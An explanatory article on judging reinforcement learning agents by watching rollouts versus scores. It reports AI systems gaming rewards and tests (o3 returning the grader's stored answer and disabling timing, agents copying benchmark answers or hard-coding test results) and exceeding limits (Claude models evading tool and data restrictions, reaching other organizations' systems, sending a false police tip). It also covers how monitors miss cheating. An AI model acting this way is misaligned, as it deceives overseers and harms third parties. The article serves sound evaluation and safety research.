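# Watching rollouts as evidence of what a reinforcement learning agent learned

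## Rollouts, scores and what "learned" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an *environment*, such as a video game, a simulated room or a computer's file system, and receives a numerical rating of the results, called the *reward*. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Developers have used the method to produce champion Go programs and walking robots, and now also use it to train language models.

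Researchers mostly judge a trained agent by its score. Many also watch its rollouts, because an agent can collect reward without doing what its designers intended. How reliable this evidence is depends on what the recording contains and what the viewer concludes from it.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, defines the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, which may omit part of the true state of the environment, and takes an *action*. The environment changes, partly in response and partly on its own, and the agent receives a new reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. Nobody can read the network's goal directly from those numbers, which is one reason people try to infer from behavior what an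 agent has learned.

One run of the agent in its environment is a *rollout*, also known as an episode or trajectory. The total reward in a rollout $\tau$ is its *return*:

$$R(\tau) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T$$

Some versions of the return $R(\tau)$ give later rewards less weight. The starting position, the environment and the policy's choices may each be random, so the same agent can produce different rollouts. The goal of training is therefore to maximize the *expected return* $J(\pi)$, the average of $R(\tau)$ over all the rollouts that a policy $\pi$ might produce.

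Stanford's *RL Basics* course notes use the same terms for low-level motor commands and for text generation or tool use. For a language-model agent that repairs software, an observation might be an error message, an action might be a command, and the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

A viewer, meaning anyone who inspects a rollout to judge the agent, sees it in one of three forms. A video is a film of the scene. A replay is a file of moves or states that the game software can use to rerun the episode, so the viewer can pause it or move the camera. A log is a written record, which for a language-model agent contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's reasoning.

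### What an average leaves out

Researchers can't run every possible rollout, so they run some and summarize the results with an *aggregate metric*, most commonly the mean return or the success rate. In a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot earns one point each time a piece of litter drops into a bin, and testers run three trained agents for five episodes each.

| Agent | Returns in five episodes | Mean | What the robot does |
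|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 11, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | Collects litter around the room and bins it |
| B | 25, 0, 0, 25, 0 | 10 | Clears the whole room if it starts near the bin, otherwise gets stuck against a wall |
| C | 9, 11, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | Bins one piece of litter, takes it out and bins it again |

The mean preserves the total number of points but not how they were spread across episodes. Testers can see that spread in the individual returns, which show that Agent B is erratic. No number of returns will distinguish Agent A from Agent C, though, because the reward counts drops into the bin and both robots make the same number of them. To tell those two apart, testers need a record of the episodes themselves.

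Both losses occur in practice. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with three standard algorithms, using ten random seeds for each combination, and had each trained agent play 100 games. On Q\*bert, agents trained with one algorithm averaged about 2,425 points, which was among their least common scores because individual agents tended to do either much worse or much better. On Breakout, the scores of another set of agents covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, with a mean of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. The standard error measures how precisely the experimenters knew the mean, but a reader could easily mistake its small size for a sign that most games ended near 209.

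Agents from separate training runs can differ in the same way. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the average return is about −425, although most agents get −450 and a few get −250. If every agent got one of those two returns, an average of −425 would mean that seven in eight got −450 and none got the average. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of scores instead of a single figure, which only requires running the finished agent more often. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism of aggregate metrics to AI evaluation generally.

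A full distribution still does nothing about Agent C. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a pair of language-model agents with the same accuracy, one of which searches for its answers while the other guesses from memory. Only the agent that searches copes with questions beyond the facts it has memorized. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, put the problem in general form. Let $M$ be the metric and $\phi$ some property of behavior that matters, such as robustness or strategy. If two policies exist with

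$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

then $M$ does not *identify* $\phi$, and no amount of care in measuring $M$ will help. One of their examples comes from simulated robot control, where Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to two settings, full on and full off. It matched the return of conventional controllers across standard benchmarks. On a physical robot such violent switching can damage the hardware, a cost that the return did not include.

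### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known real counterpart of Agent C is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was using the game as part of a large collection to train and measure agents. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

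The agent found a way to earn points without racing. It steered in a large circle through an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, this strategy earned more points than a boat can earn by completing the course normally, and the agent's average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

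In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the loop to faulty reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal as well as for reaching it. Rewards for intermediate steps can change which policy is best unless the designer constructs them in a particular mathematical way. Here they made circling a better policy than racing. In OpenAI's account, these rewards were the game's own scoring, which the researchers had adopted without expecting trouble.

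Diagnosing the agent's behavior requires both the score and the video. The benchmark figure accurately reported the points the agent collected, but someone who saw only that figure would have concluded that OpenAI had trained a better racer than the human players. Someone who saw the video would have known within a minute that the boat was not racing. The video alone could also mislead, because a burning boat that rams its rivals and heads the wrong way looks like the work of an agent that never learned to steer. The score establishes that the circling earns points, so a viewer who has both can see that the designers were rewarding something they did not want.

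CoastRunners is also an easy case, because viewers know what a boat race should look like and can plainly see the boat going in circles. The fact that people could spot this fault at a glance is weak evidence that they could spot a subtler one the same way.

### Reward hacking, wrong goals and unsafe strategies

The points in CoastRunners were a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. *Reward hacking*, which Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming, means earning high proxy reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. An *exploit* is the particular behavior that does this, such as the lagoon loop. High proxy reward distinguishes a reward-hacking agent from an incompetent one, which scores badly because it cannot do what is rewarded.

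Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalized this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the proxy with a true reward that captures what the designers want, and call the proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, across all policies that may choose actions at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, which would make that reward useless as a guide. A proxy that looks sensible can therefore still be open to exploits. But the theorem covers every possible policy, including those that training would never reach, so it shows that a hack is possible, not that a given agent will find one.

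Deciding whether an agent has hacked its reward also requires a threshold for how low its true return must be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the true return of a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. An agent trained on the proxy is hacking when its true return falls below that threshold, $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$. For a driving agent, the base policy might be ordinary human driving. If the true reward in CoastRunners is finishing the race, the circling boat has a lower true return than almost any person who tries to finish, so it counts as hacking relative to that person.

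In most inspections nobody has written down the true reward, so viewers rely on their own sense of what the task is for. They can mistake a welcome invention for an exploit, or an exploit for a welcome invention. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from exploits to welcome inventions, and concede that there is no objective way to separate them. Their example of an invention is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts. Strange behavior in a rollout is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish which kind of solution the agent has found. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces the problem beyond games, from the circling boat to current language-model agents that hard-code the answers to the tests that check their work.

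In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is correct and the problem appears only when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the case where an agent continues to act capably in a new environment but gets low reward because it appears to optimize something other than the reward it was trained on. The paper calls the designers' goal the *intended objective* and the goal the agent appears to pursue the *behavioral objective*. For instance, an agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level kept running to the right when the experimenters moved the coin.

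An experiment in a three-dimensional simulated world puts this failure next to plain incompetence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. During training a second player, an expert bot, visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then made two separate changes:

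- They flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is incompetence.
- They replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered skillfully around the obstacles and followed this bot from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the negative rewards. This is goal misgeneralization.

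An incompetent agent can no longer act effectively in the new conditions, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal still acts effectively, but toward the wrong end. The competent failure was worse here, since an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The two faults also need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A better model would probably fix incompetence, but if the agent's estimate of reward is biased, the better model lets the agent plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

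An *unsafe strategy* is a way of doing the intended task that risks causing harm that the reward does not account for. The on-off controller is an example if its owner plans to run it on a real robot. Unlike an incompetent agent, which causes damage because it lacks control, an agent with an unsafe strategy is in control and takes the risk as part of how it succeeds.

An agent may score low in new conditions because it is incompetent or because its goal misgeneralized. It may score high because it did the task as intended, found an exploit or used an unsafe strategy. Watching rollouts helps most with telling these cases apart.

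### Description, prediction and explanation

"The agent learned to circle the lagoon" can mean three things, which need different amounts of evidence. It can be a *description* of what the agent did in the recorded episodes, a *prediction* of what the agent will do in episodes that nobody has watched, perhaps on another course, or an *explanation* of which cues or aims produce the behavior. For example, the agent might circle because it steers toward visible targets or because it repeats a fixed sequence of turns.

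An attentive viewer can describe what an agent did from a complete recording. Predicting what the agent will do takes many episodes, because rollouts vary by chance, and those episodes have to come from the conditions the prediction is about. A viewer could have correctly described a hundred recordings of the sphere agent following its expert and still not known what it would do if a bad guide replaced the expert.

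Explaining an agent's behavior takes more evidence than describing it, because different causes can produce the same film. Cherep and colleagues cite a comparison by Raffin and colleagues between learned walking controllers and a simple oscillator, which sends out a fixed rhythm without using sensor readings. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got sharply worse and the oscillator kept working. The experimenters needed a deliberate change, an *intervention*, to show which controllers depended on sensor readings. The film of the boat leaves a similar question open. OpenAI's post describes the agent as "timing its movement" to meet the returning targets. The film shows that the boat arrived on time, but the film alone cannot establish that the boat was responding to the targets, because it might have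 been circling at a speed that happened to fit.

Claims about an agent's aims are even harder to support than claims about the cues it uses. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) states that no one can yet show conclusively that the published examples of goal misgeneralization involve the kind of learned goal the theory supposes. It adds that outside the laboratory a wrong goal often comes with incompetence, which makes the two harder to tell apart than in the sphere experiment. Shah and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by using a weaker definition. They call a goal "consistent" with an agent's behavior if an observer can view that behavior as performing the corresponding task well. Several goals may meet this definition at once, and it doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

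Cherep and colleagues call it good practice to look through a few rollouts after training, but say this is not enough, because small samples are unreliable and viewers tend to find what they expect. The warning applies more to claims that an agent is safe than to claims that it has an exploit. One recording of the lagoon loop proves that the agent has an exploit, whatever the other episodes contain. A viewer who calls the agent safe after a few clean recordings is predicting how it will behave in episodes they haven't seen.

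## How documented cases of reward hacking came to light

A single recording can prove that an agent has an exploit, but training and testing produce far more rollouts than anyone watches, so researchers need a reason to look at a particular agent. In many published cases the reason was an unusual number, such as an implausibly high score or an unexpectedly long training time, and researchers found the cause by watching the recording. Other exploits produced no unusual numbers, and people found them through expert review, through systematic searches or, at least once, by accident.

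Many of the most detailed accounts of how reward hacking was discovered come from *digital evolution*, a close relative of reinforcement learning. An evolutionary program generates many candidate designs, scores each one with a *fitness function*, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. The fitness function acts as a proxy reward and can be exploited in the same way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand reports from researchers who ran such experiments. These reports often include what the researchers expected and when they became suspicious, which ordinary papers tend to leave out.

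Three organizations have described their own searches for reward hacking by language-model agents. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains how the nonprofit evaluator looked for cheating in its test runs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues examined logs from a large comparison of agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions the company's Claude models took on real websites and systems.

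The table compares ten cases. The first six come from Lehman and colleagues, and the Lego case comes from Krakovna and colleagues. "Watching" here includes reading a log or examining a finished design.

| Case | What the score showed | What prompted a closer look | What looking revealed | Was watching enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krcah's jumping creatures | Jumps almost ten times better than before | The size of the improvement | Tall creatures toppled over and swung a foot into the air | Yes |
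| OSCAR-6 robot arm | Success, after five times the usual training | The slow training | The main motor was dead, and the arm turned itself by whipping its elbow | Yes |
| Aircraft braking | Nearly perfect braking almost at once | Easy success on a hard problem | Enormous forces overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero | No, the fault was in the arithmetic |
| GenProg's target files | Many perfect programs, all of a sudden | The sudden jump | The programs were still broken, and one of them had deleted the answer files | Only to show that the programs were broken |
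| Q\*bert | Nearly a million points, against a previous best of about 24,000 | Not reported | The game stuck after the first level and kept awarding points | Yes for the exploit, no for the bug behind it |
| Underground rock layouts | Very high scores | An expert's examination | Chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept | Yes, for an expert |
| Lego stacking | High reward for the height of a block's bottom face | Not reported | The arm flipped the block over and never stacked it | Yes |
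| RE-Bench research tasks | Some scores far above the rest | Those scores | The model had tampered with the scoring or copied a stored answer | Often, but some cases needed a careful reading of the code |
| AssistantBench web questions | Nothing unusual | A systematic search of the logs | Agents had found the benchmark's own answers in eight cases | Yes, once the search had found the right logs |
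| Claude on real websites | No reported part in the discovery | A review of old logs | The models had worked around restrictions | Yes, but more than two months late in one case |

### From an odd number to the recording

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could jump. His first fitness function measured the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but occasionally it also produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore changed the function to measure the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would earn nothing.

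Some of the creatures that evolved next were very tall, and their jumps scored almost ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the fitness function scored the somersault as an enormous jump.

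Krcah used the score to choose which creatures to watch, and within seconds of watching he could see what they were doing. The somersault appeared after he had fixed the first loophole, so anyone who trusted the fixed measure without watching again would have reported record-breaking jumpers.

Unusually slow training can also prompt researchers to watch rollouts. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, toward a target. In a newly modified version of the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before to produce networks that could reach the target. Lehman and colleagues report that when the researchers watched the arm, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot around. It repeated this until it reached the target. A bug in the modified simulator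 had disabled the main motor. The success rate would not have exposed the bug, because the arm still reached the target.

Both discoveries depended on knowing roughly what results to expect. Moriarty and Miikkulainen knew how long training had taken in the old simulator, and Krcah had earlier jumps to compare against. A team running either experiment for the first time would have had less reason to find its results strange.

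In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop an aircraft as it landed on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected progress to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and so suspected the physics simulator.

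The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero. Some of the evolved controllers applied so much force that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The fitness function penalized mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot, so a force of zero scored perfectly on that measure. The same controller would have been disastrous on a real carrier. A picture of the landing does not show the force calculation, so Feldt had to find the cause by ruling out other explanations and checking the arithmetic.

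Inspection revealed only part of the problem in GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolving changes to them. In one set of experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted the stored files when it ran, so the test had nothing to compare against and gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

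Most of the programs with perfect scores had therefore done nothing to earn them. A researcher could have watched one of them run from start to finish and seen it fail without finding anything that explained its score, because the cause was in another candidate's run.

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. A team at the University of Freiburg trained an agent on it with an evolutionary method and found that the agent was exploiting two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the agent repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it, collecting points for the kill without losing a life. The second bug was new. If the agent finished the first level with a particular sequence of moves, the platforms began to blink instead of the game advancing, and the agent collected points while moving about seemingly at random. This raised the record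 from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The original developers of a different version of the game had not known about this bug.

Lehman and colleagues do not report why the team first looked at the recording. A fortyfold jump in the record would have been reason enough, but the score on the screen might have looked unremarkable. The game's counter resets to zero after 99,999, so the last frame of an episode would have shown only a fraction of the total. The recording makes the exploit obvious but doesn't show why the game fails to advance, which was still unexplained when the anecdote was published.

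### Odd numbers with innocent explanations

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to cope with broken legs, so they had a program search a simulator for many different ways of walking. For every combination of how much each foot touched the ground, the program looked for the fastest gait. One combination required that no foot ever touch the ground. The researchers assumed this was impossible, but the program found a gait that did it. When they watched the video, they saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

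As with Krcah's jumpers, the researchers watched the recording because the result seemed impossible, but Lehman and colleagues class the elbow walk as a legitimate solution. The robot was walking without its feet touching the ground. Until the researchers watched it, a fault in the simulator could have explained the result equally well.

Another false alarm shows that watching is not always the right way to check a suspected exploit. Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward one selected input signal and ignore the others. The system produced a program that seemed to have too few rules to do the task. The experimenters suspected that it was exploiting a bug in the fitness calculation, so they ran it on every possible input. It gave the right answer every time. When they read the code closely, they found that the program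 relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules, which let it omit rules that a person would have written out.

Hodjat's team could test every possible input because the problem was small. A few recorded runs would have shown correct answers, but so would a few runs of a program that failed only on rare inputs. Nobody can test a robot or a web-browsing agent in every situation, so doubts about a result there may last longer.

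A strange number, like strange behavior, is therefore not enough to tell whether a system has exploited a fault. Feldt's controllers and Hodjat's program raised similar suspicions, but only the controllers had exploited one.

### Exploits behind ordinary scores

In Marc Schoenauer's work in geophysics, the score aroused no suspicion. The program had to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its fitness function was a standard criterion from geology, based on how the waves line up. The program produced layouts with very high scores, and the experimenters were delighted. Then an expert examined the layouts, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could take them for solutions.

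The experimenters had hoped for high scores, so the scores gave them no reason to doubt the result. The fault in the layouts was obvious to a specialist, but not to someone who didn't know what rock formations look like. Viewers needed no specialist knowledge to see what was wrong with the CoastRunners boat's behavior.

In the Lego case described by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to place a red block on top of a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping and stacking raise that face to the same height and earn the same reward, but anyone watching a video could tell them apart at a glance. Krakovna and colleagues do not report how the researchers first noticed the flip.

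A film of the behavior would also have looked fine in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who evolved simulated animals that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison changed from one generation to the next so that evolution could not build in the answer. Some of the animals' networks did well, as the researchers had hoped, but the researchers were surprised to find that these networks had almost no connections and did not use most of what the animals could sense.

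The experiment had presented food and poison in strict alternation. The networks alternated too, eating after a refusal and refusing after a meal, without identifying either object. A viewer would have seen an animal repeatedly eat the food and leave the poison, and would naturally have concluded that it could tell them apart. The researchers fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

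Adrian Thompson had a similar surprise after evolving a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly, but further investigation showed that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. When Thompson switched off parts that seemed to be disconnected, performance got worse. Watching the circuit work in the same laboratory would have shown only that it succeeded.

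### Language-model agents

METR looked for reward hacking by reading the runs with anomalously high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The tasks have open-ended scores, so an exploit can produce a result far above the rest. In one of these runs, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also switched off the step that made the timing accurate, so the solution appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

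METR found hacks in three families of tasks by looking into high scores. It then read every run that o3 had made in those families and found far more cases. Many were failed attempts at cheating, which had not produced high scores. On one task, o3 eventually tried to cheat in every run. Krcah's method of looking where the numbers are strange would have caught the successful attempts and missed the failed ones, although a failed attempt is equally good evidence of what the agent has learned to try.

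The method does not work on another METR collection, HCAST. Many HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, and no score can exceed 1, so a pass obtained by cheating looks the same as an honest one. METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's outputs and flag suspected cheating, and people then reviewed the flagged runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose which runs to read.

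METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST and about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a rate more than 43 times higher. METR suggests that the rates may differ because the agent could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks there may be harder, and the surrounding software was different. Some of the gap may also come from more thorough reading, because people read every run in three RE-Bench task families, but on HCAST they read only the runs that a model had flagged.

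Reviewers could settle many of these cases by reading the logs, because the agents described their own strategies. In the graphics task, o3 wrote in its code comments that it would return the stored answer if it could find it. Without such an explanation, according to METR, a reviewer may need to know the task well and read the code carefully to tell a clever optimization from a cheat. Some runs were ambiguous even then. On a programming-contest task, o3 often assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that the label was debatable.

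Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Without waiting for a suspicious score, they then searched the logs from several of the benchmarks for behavior that accuracy does not measure. They used Docent, a tool in which language models read logs and mark passages that match a written description, and applied it to 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks.

On AssistantBench, which consists of questions that an agent must research on the web, the search found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer in the published dataset or in a paper online. A copied answer scores the same as one the agent worked out, and eight copied answers are unlikely to make the average score look unusual. Some agents also raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns when they were supposed to search the web. On two other benchmarks, agents hard-coded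 plausible-looking results to pass the tests.

TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, came with an agent whose instructions included worked examples, and some of those examples were actual questions from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues learned this from the logs after they had finished and paid for the runs, and they threw out the results. As with the OSCAR-6 arm, looking at behavior exposed a human mistake, but here no unusual number had prompted anyone to look.

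Kapoor and colleagues also found differences in the logs between failures that the benchmarks score the same. A web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details while trying. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong card. An inspector who opened only the surprisingly good runs would have missed these failures, because a low score is not unusual in itself.

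Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent by reading a sample of the logs it had flagged. This measures how often its flags were correct, but not how many cases it missed, because those would be among the logs it did not flag.

### Anthropic's search through old logs

Anthropic's October 2026 report also came out of a search that began after the events. It describes four kinds of unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and systems: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form that the model should have left alone, getting around a restriction on data, and getting around a restriction on one of the model's own tools. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Most happened when a model met an obstacle while trying to finish an ordinary assignment, so they resemble unsafe strategies more than attempts to inflate a score.

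According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of Anthropic's report, the company discovered most of the cases by reviewing its evaluation logs, starting in July. It began with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection, moved on to tests that had one by design, and then widened the search to milder incidents. Anthropic staff first noticed the workaround for the restricted tool, and the operator of an outside service that the models had used also reported it. Park mentions no unusual scores in describing how the cases were found.

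In one case with a public timeline, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) dates this to July 18. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). It is less certain when Anthropic itself found the case. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it more than two months after the event.

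Records of the action existed throughout that time. Anthropic had its log, and the police had the tip itself, which Fortune reports had been marked as spam and never passed on. The police found the tip only after Anthropic told them to look. Neither record was hard to understand, but more than two months passed before anyone read the log with the right question in mind.

A more serious set of incidents took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 logs of tests in which it believed a model might have reached the internet. The AI agent it used to find the relevant logs had missed a group of them. Anthropic discovered that group in August, while gathering logs to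 share with METR, and found in it a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

The first search missed the January incident because the 141,000 logs selected for review did not include it, so even a reviewer who judged every log correctly would have missed it.

Anthropic then ran a much broader search. It scanned about 481 million logs for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged logs. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is stronger evidence than the first search provided, but finding four known incidents is a small test of the search's accuracy, and Anthropic knew about all four when it designed the search.

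### Why lists of cases cannot give a detection rate

These histories contain many exploits that people recognized as soon as they looked, and it is tempting to conclude that looking usually works. That conclusion needs a detection rate, meaning the share of all exploits, in some group of agents, that watching would expose:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{N_{\text{found}}}{N_{\text{found}} + N_{\text{missed}}}$$

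A list of known cases can supply $N_{\text{found}}$ at best. It contains no information about $N_{\text{missed}}$, because nobody can list an exploit that nobody noticed. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. Their list would be the same whether people had missed 6 other examples, which would make the detection rate 91 percent, or 5,940, which would make it 1 percent.

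Even $N_{\text{found}}$ is incomplete. Researchers who notice an exploit usually fix the bug and carry on, and Lehman and colleagues observe that most such stories circulate only by word of mouth. They collected stories by sending a call to mailing lists for digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. A behavior therefore appears in the collection only if somebody noticed it, understood it, thought it worth telling, and saw the call, and the editors then chose the story.

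Several of these steps favor exploits that look striking on video. People retell the story of a creature that somersaults when it should jump, and it makes a good clip, but there is nothing to film when a model passes a test because it has memorized part of the answer. The collections therefore overrepresent exploits that are easy to spot by watching. This selection partly explains the many affirmative answers in the last column of the table, since most of the rows come from such collections.

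Some exploits in the collections deceived observers for a time. A simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball, and digital organisms learned to "play dead" whenever the experimenter tested them. Both are known because somebody eventually detected them, so an equally good deception that nobody has detected would be missing from every list.

Hindsight adds a second distortion. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know how it turned out. They were defending experimenters who had failed to anticipate an exploit, but the warning applies equally to people watching recordings. A reader who already knows that the Lego arm flips the block will see the flip immediately in the video, but might have missed it in an unlabeled batch of recordings that mostly showed nothing wrong.

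Estimating what a search misses requires searching the same material again in a different way. METR did this on a small scale with RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It compared the cases it could find through high scores alone with those its monitoring model flagged. METR found two of the five known cases of reward hacking with both methods, two only with the monitor, and one only through high scores.

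Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Their simplest method multiplies the two catches and divides by the overlap. Here it gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6$$

which suggests one further case that neither method found. With counts this small the estimate is very rough. It also assumes that the two methods work independently, so that a case which escapes one is no more likely than any other to escape the other. If blatant cheating is easy for both methods to catch and subtle cheating is hard for both, the true number is higher. METR drew the same lesson without the calculation, and warned that its figures might be a significant underestimate.

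Penalizing the reward hacking that developers detect can make the rest harder to find. METR considers a company that uses a monitoring model to catch reward hacking and penalizes the agent in training each time. The agent would have less reason to cheat openly, but any cheating that the monitor could not recognize would still earn reward. The visible cases would disappear first, so a falling count could mean either that the agent had stopped cheating or that it had become harder to catch. METR advises checking more carefully if the blatant cases stop appearing. It also suggests using each detected exploit to fix the scoring so that the same trick no longer earns reward.

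## Measurements that expose reward hacking without watching

METR's warning that penalties can push cheating out of sight is one case of a wider problem with numbers. Training favors whatever raises the proxy reward, by any route. Suppose the proxy $\tilde{R}$ is the true reward $R$ plus an error $E$, which covers everything the proxy pays for that the designers did not want:

$$\tilde{R} = R + E$$

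An agent can raise $\tilde{R}$ by improving either term, and the training score rises in both cases. The score is therefore a poor way to detect a hack unless it is implausibly high, as in METR's RE-Bench runs. Researchers can also track a measurement that training does not reward the agent for improving. If that measurement gets worse while the training score rises, they have a reason to investigate.

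### Second measurements

The hypothetical litter robots A and C had identical returns. If the room starts with 25 pieces of litter, we can tell them apart with three extra counts and no video.

| Average per episode | Agent A | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 10 |
| Different pieces binned | 10 | 1 |
| Pieces left on the floor | 15 | 24 |
| Times a piece came out of the bin | 0 | 9 |

The number of pieces of litter left on the floor is the most useful of these measurements because it depends on the state of the room, whatever method the robot used. It would expose even an exploit that nobody had imagined, provided the exploit left litter on the floor.

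Other measurements are cheap because the training software already has the data:

- **Reward components.** Many rewards are sums of several terms, and a log of each term shows which one the agent lives on. For the CoastRunners boat, researchers would have had to add a term for progress around the course, which they could have recorded without rewarding it.
- **The spread of returns.** An exploit that works only from some starting positions can split the returns into two clusters. So can honest incompetence, as with Agent B.
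- **Episode length.** An agent that collects points in a loop has no reason to finish, so its episodes tend to run until the time limit.
- **Running time.** The o3 code that appeared to run almost infinitely fast gave itself away by its timing.

Researchers can also close a suspected loophole and score the agent again. Hoang did this with a chess task in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026). The prompt told OpenAI's Astra model that the test measured "your ability" to beat the best chess programs, and a chess engine was available. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" requiring the model to rely on its own thinking. In five further attempts, Astra didn't use the engine and lost every game. The drop shows that the wins came from the engine. It doesn't settle whether using the engine was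 cheating, and Hoang argues that the first prompt left this open.

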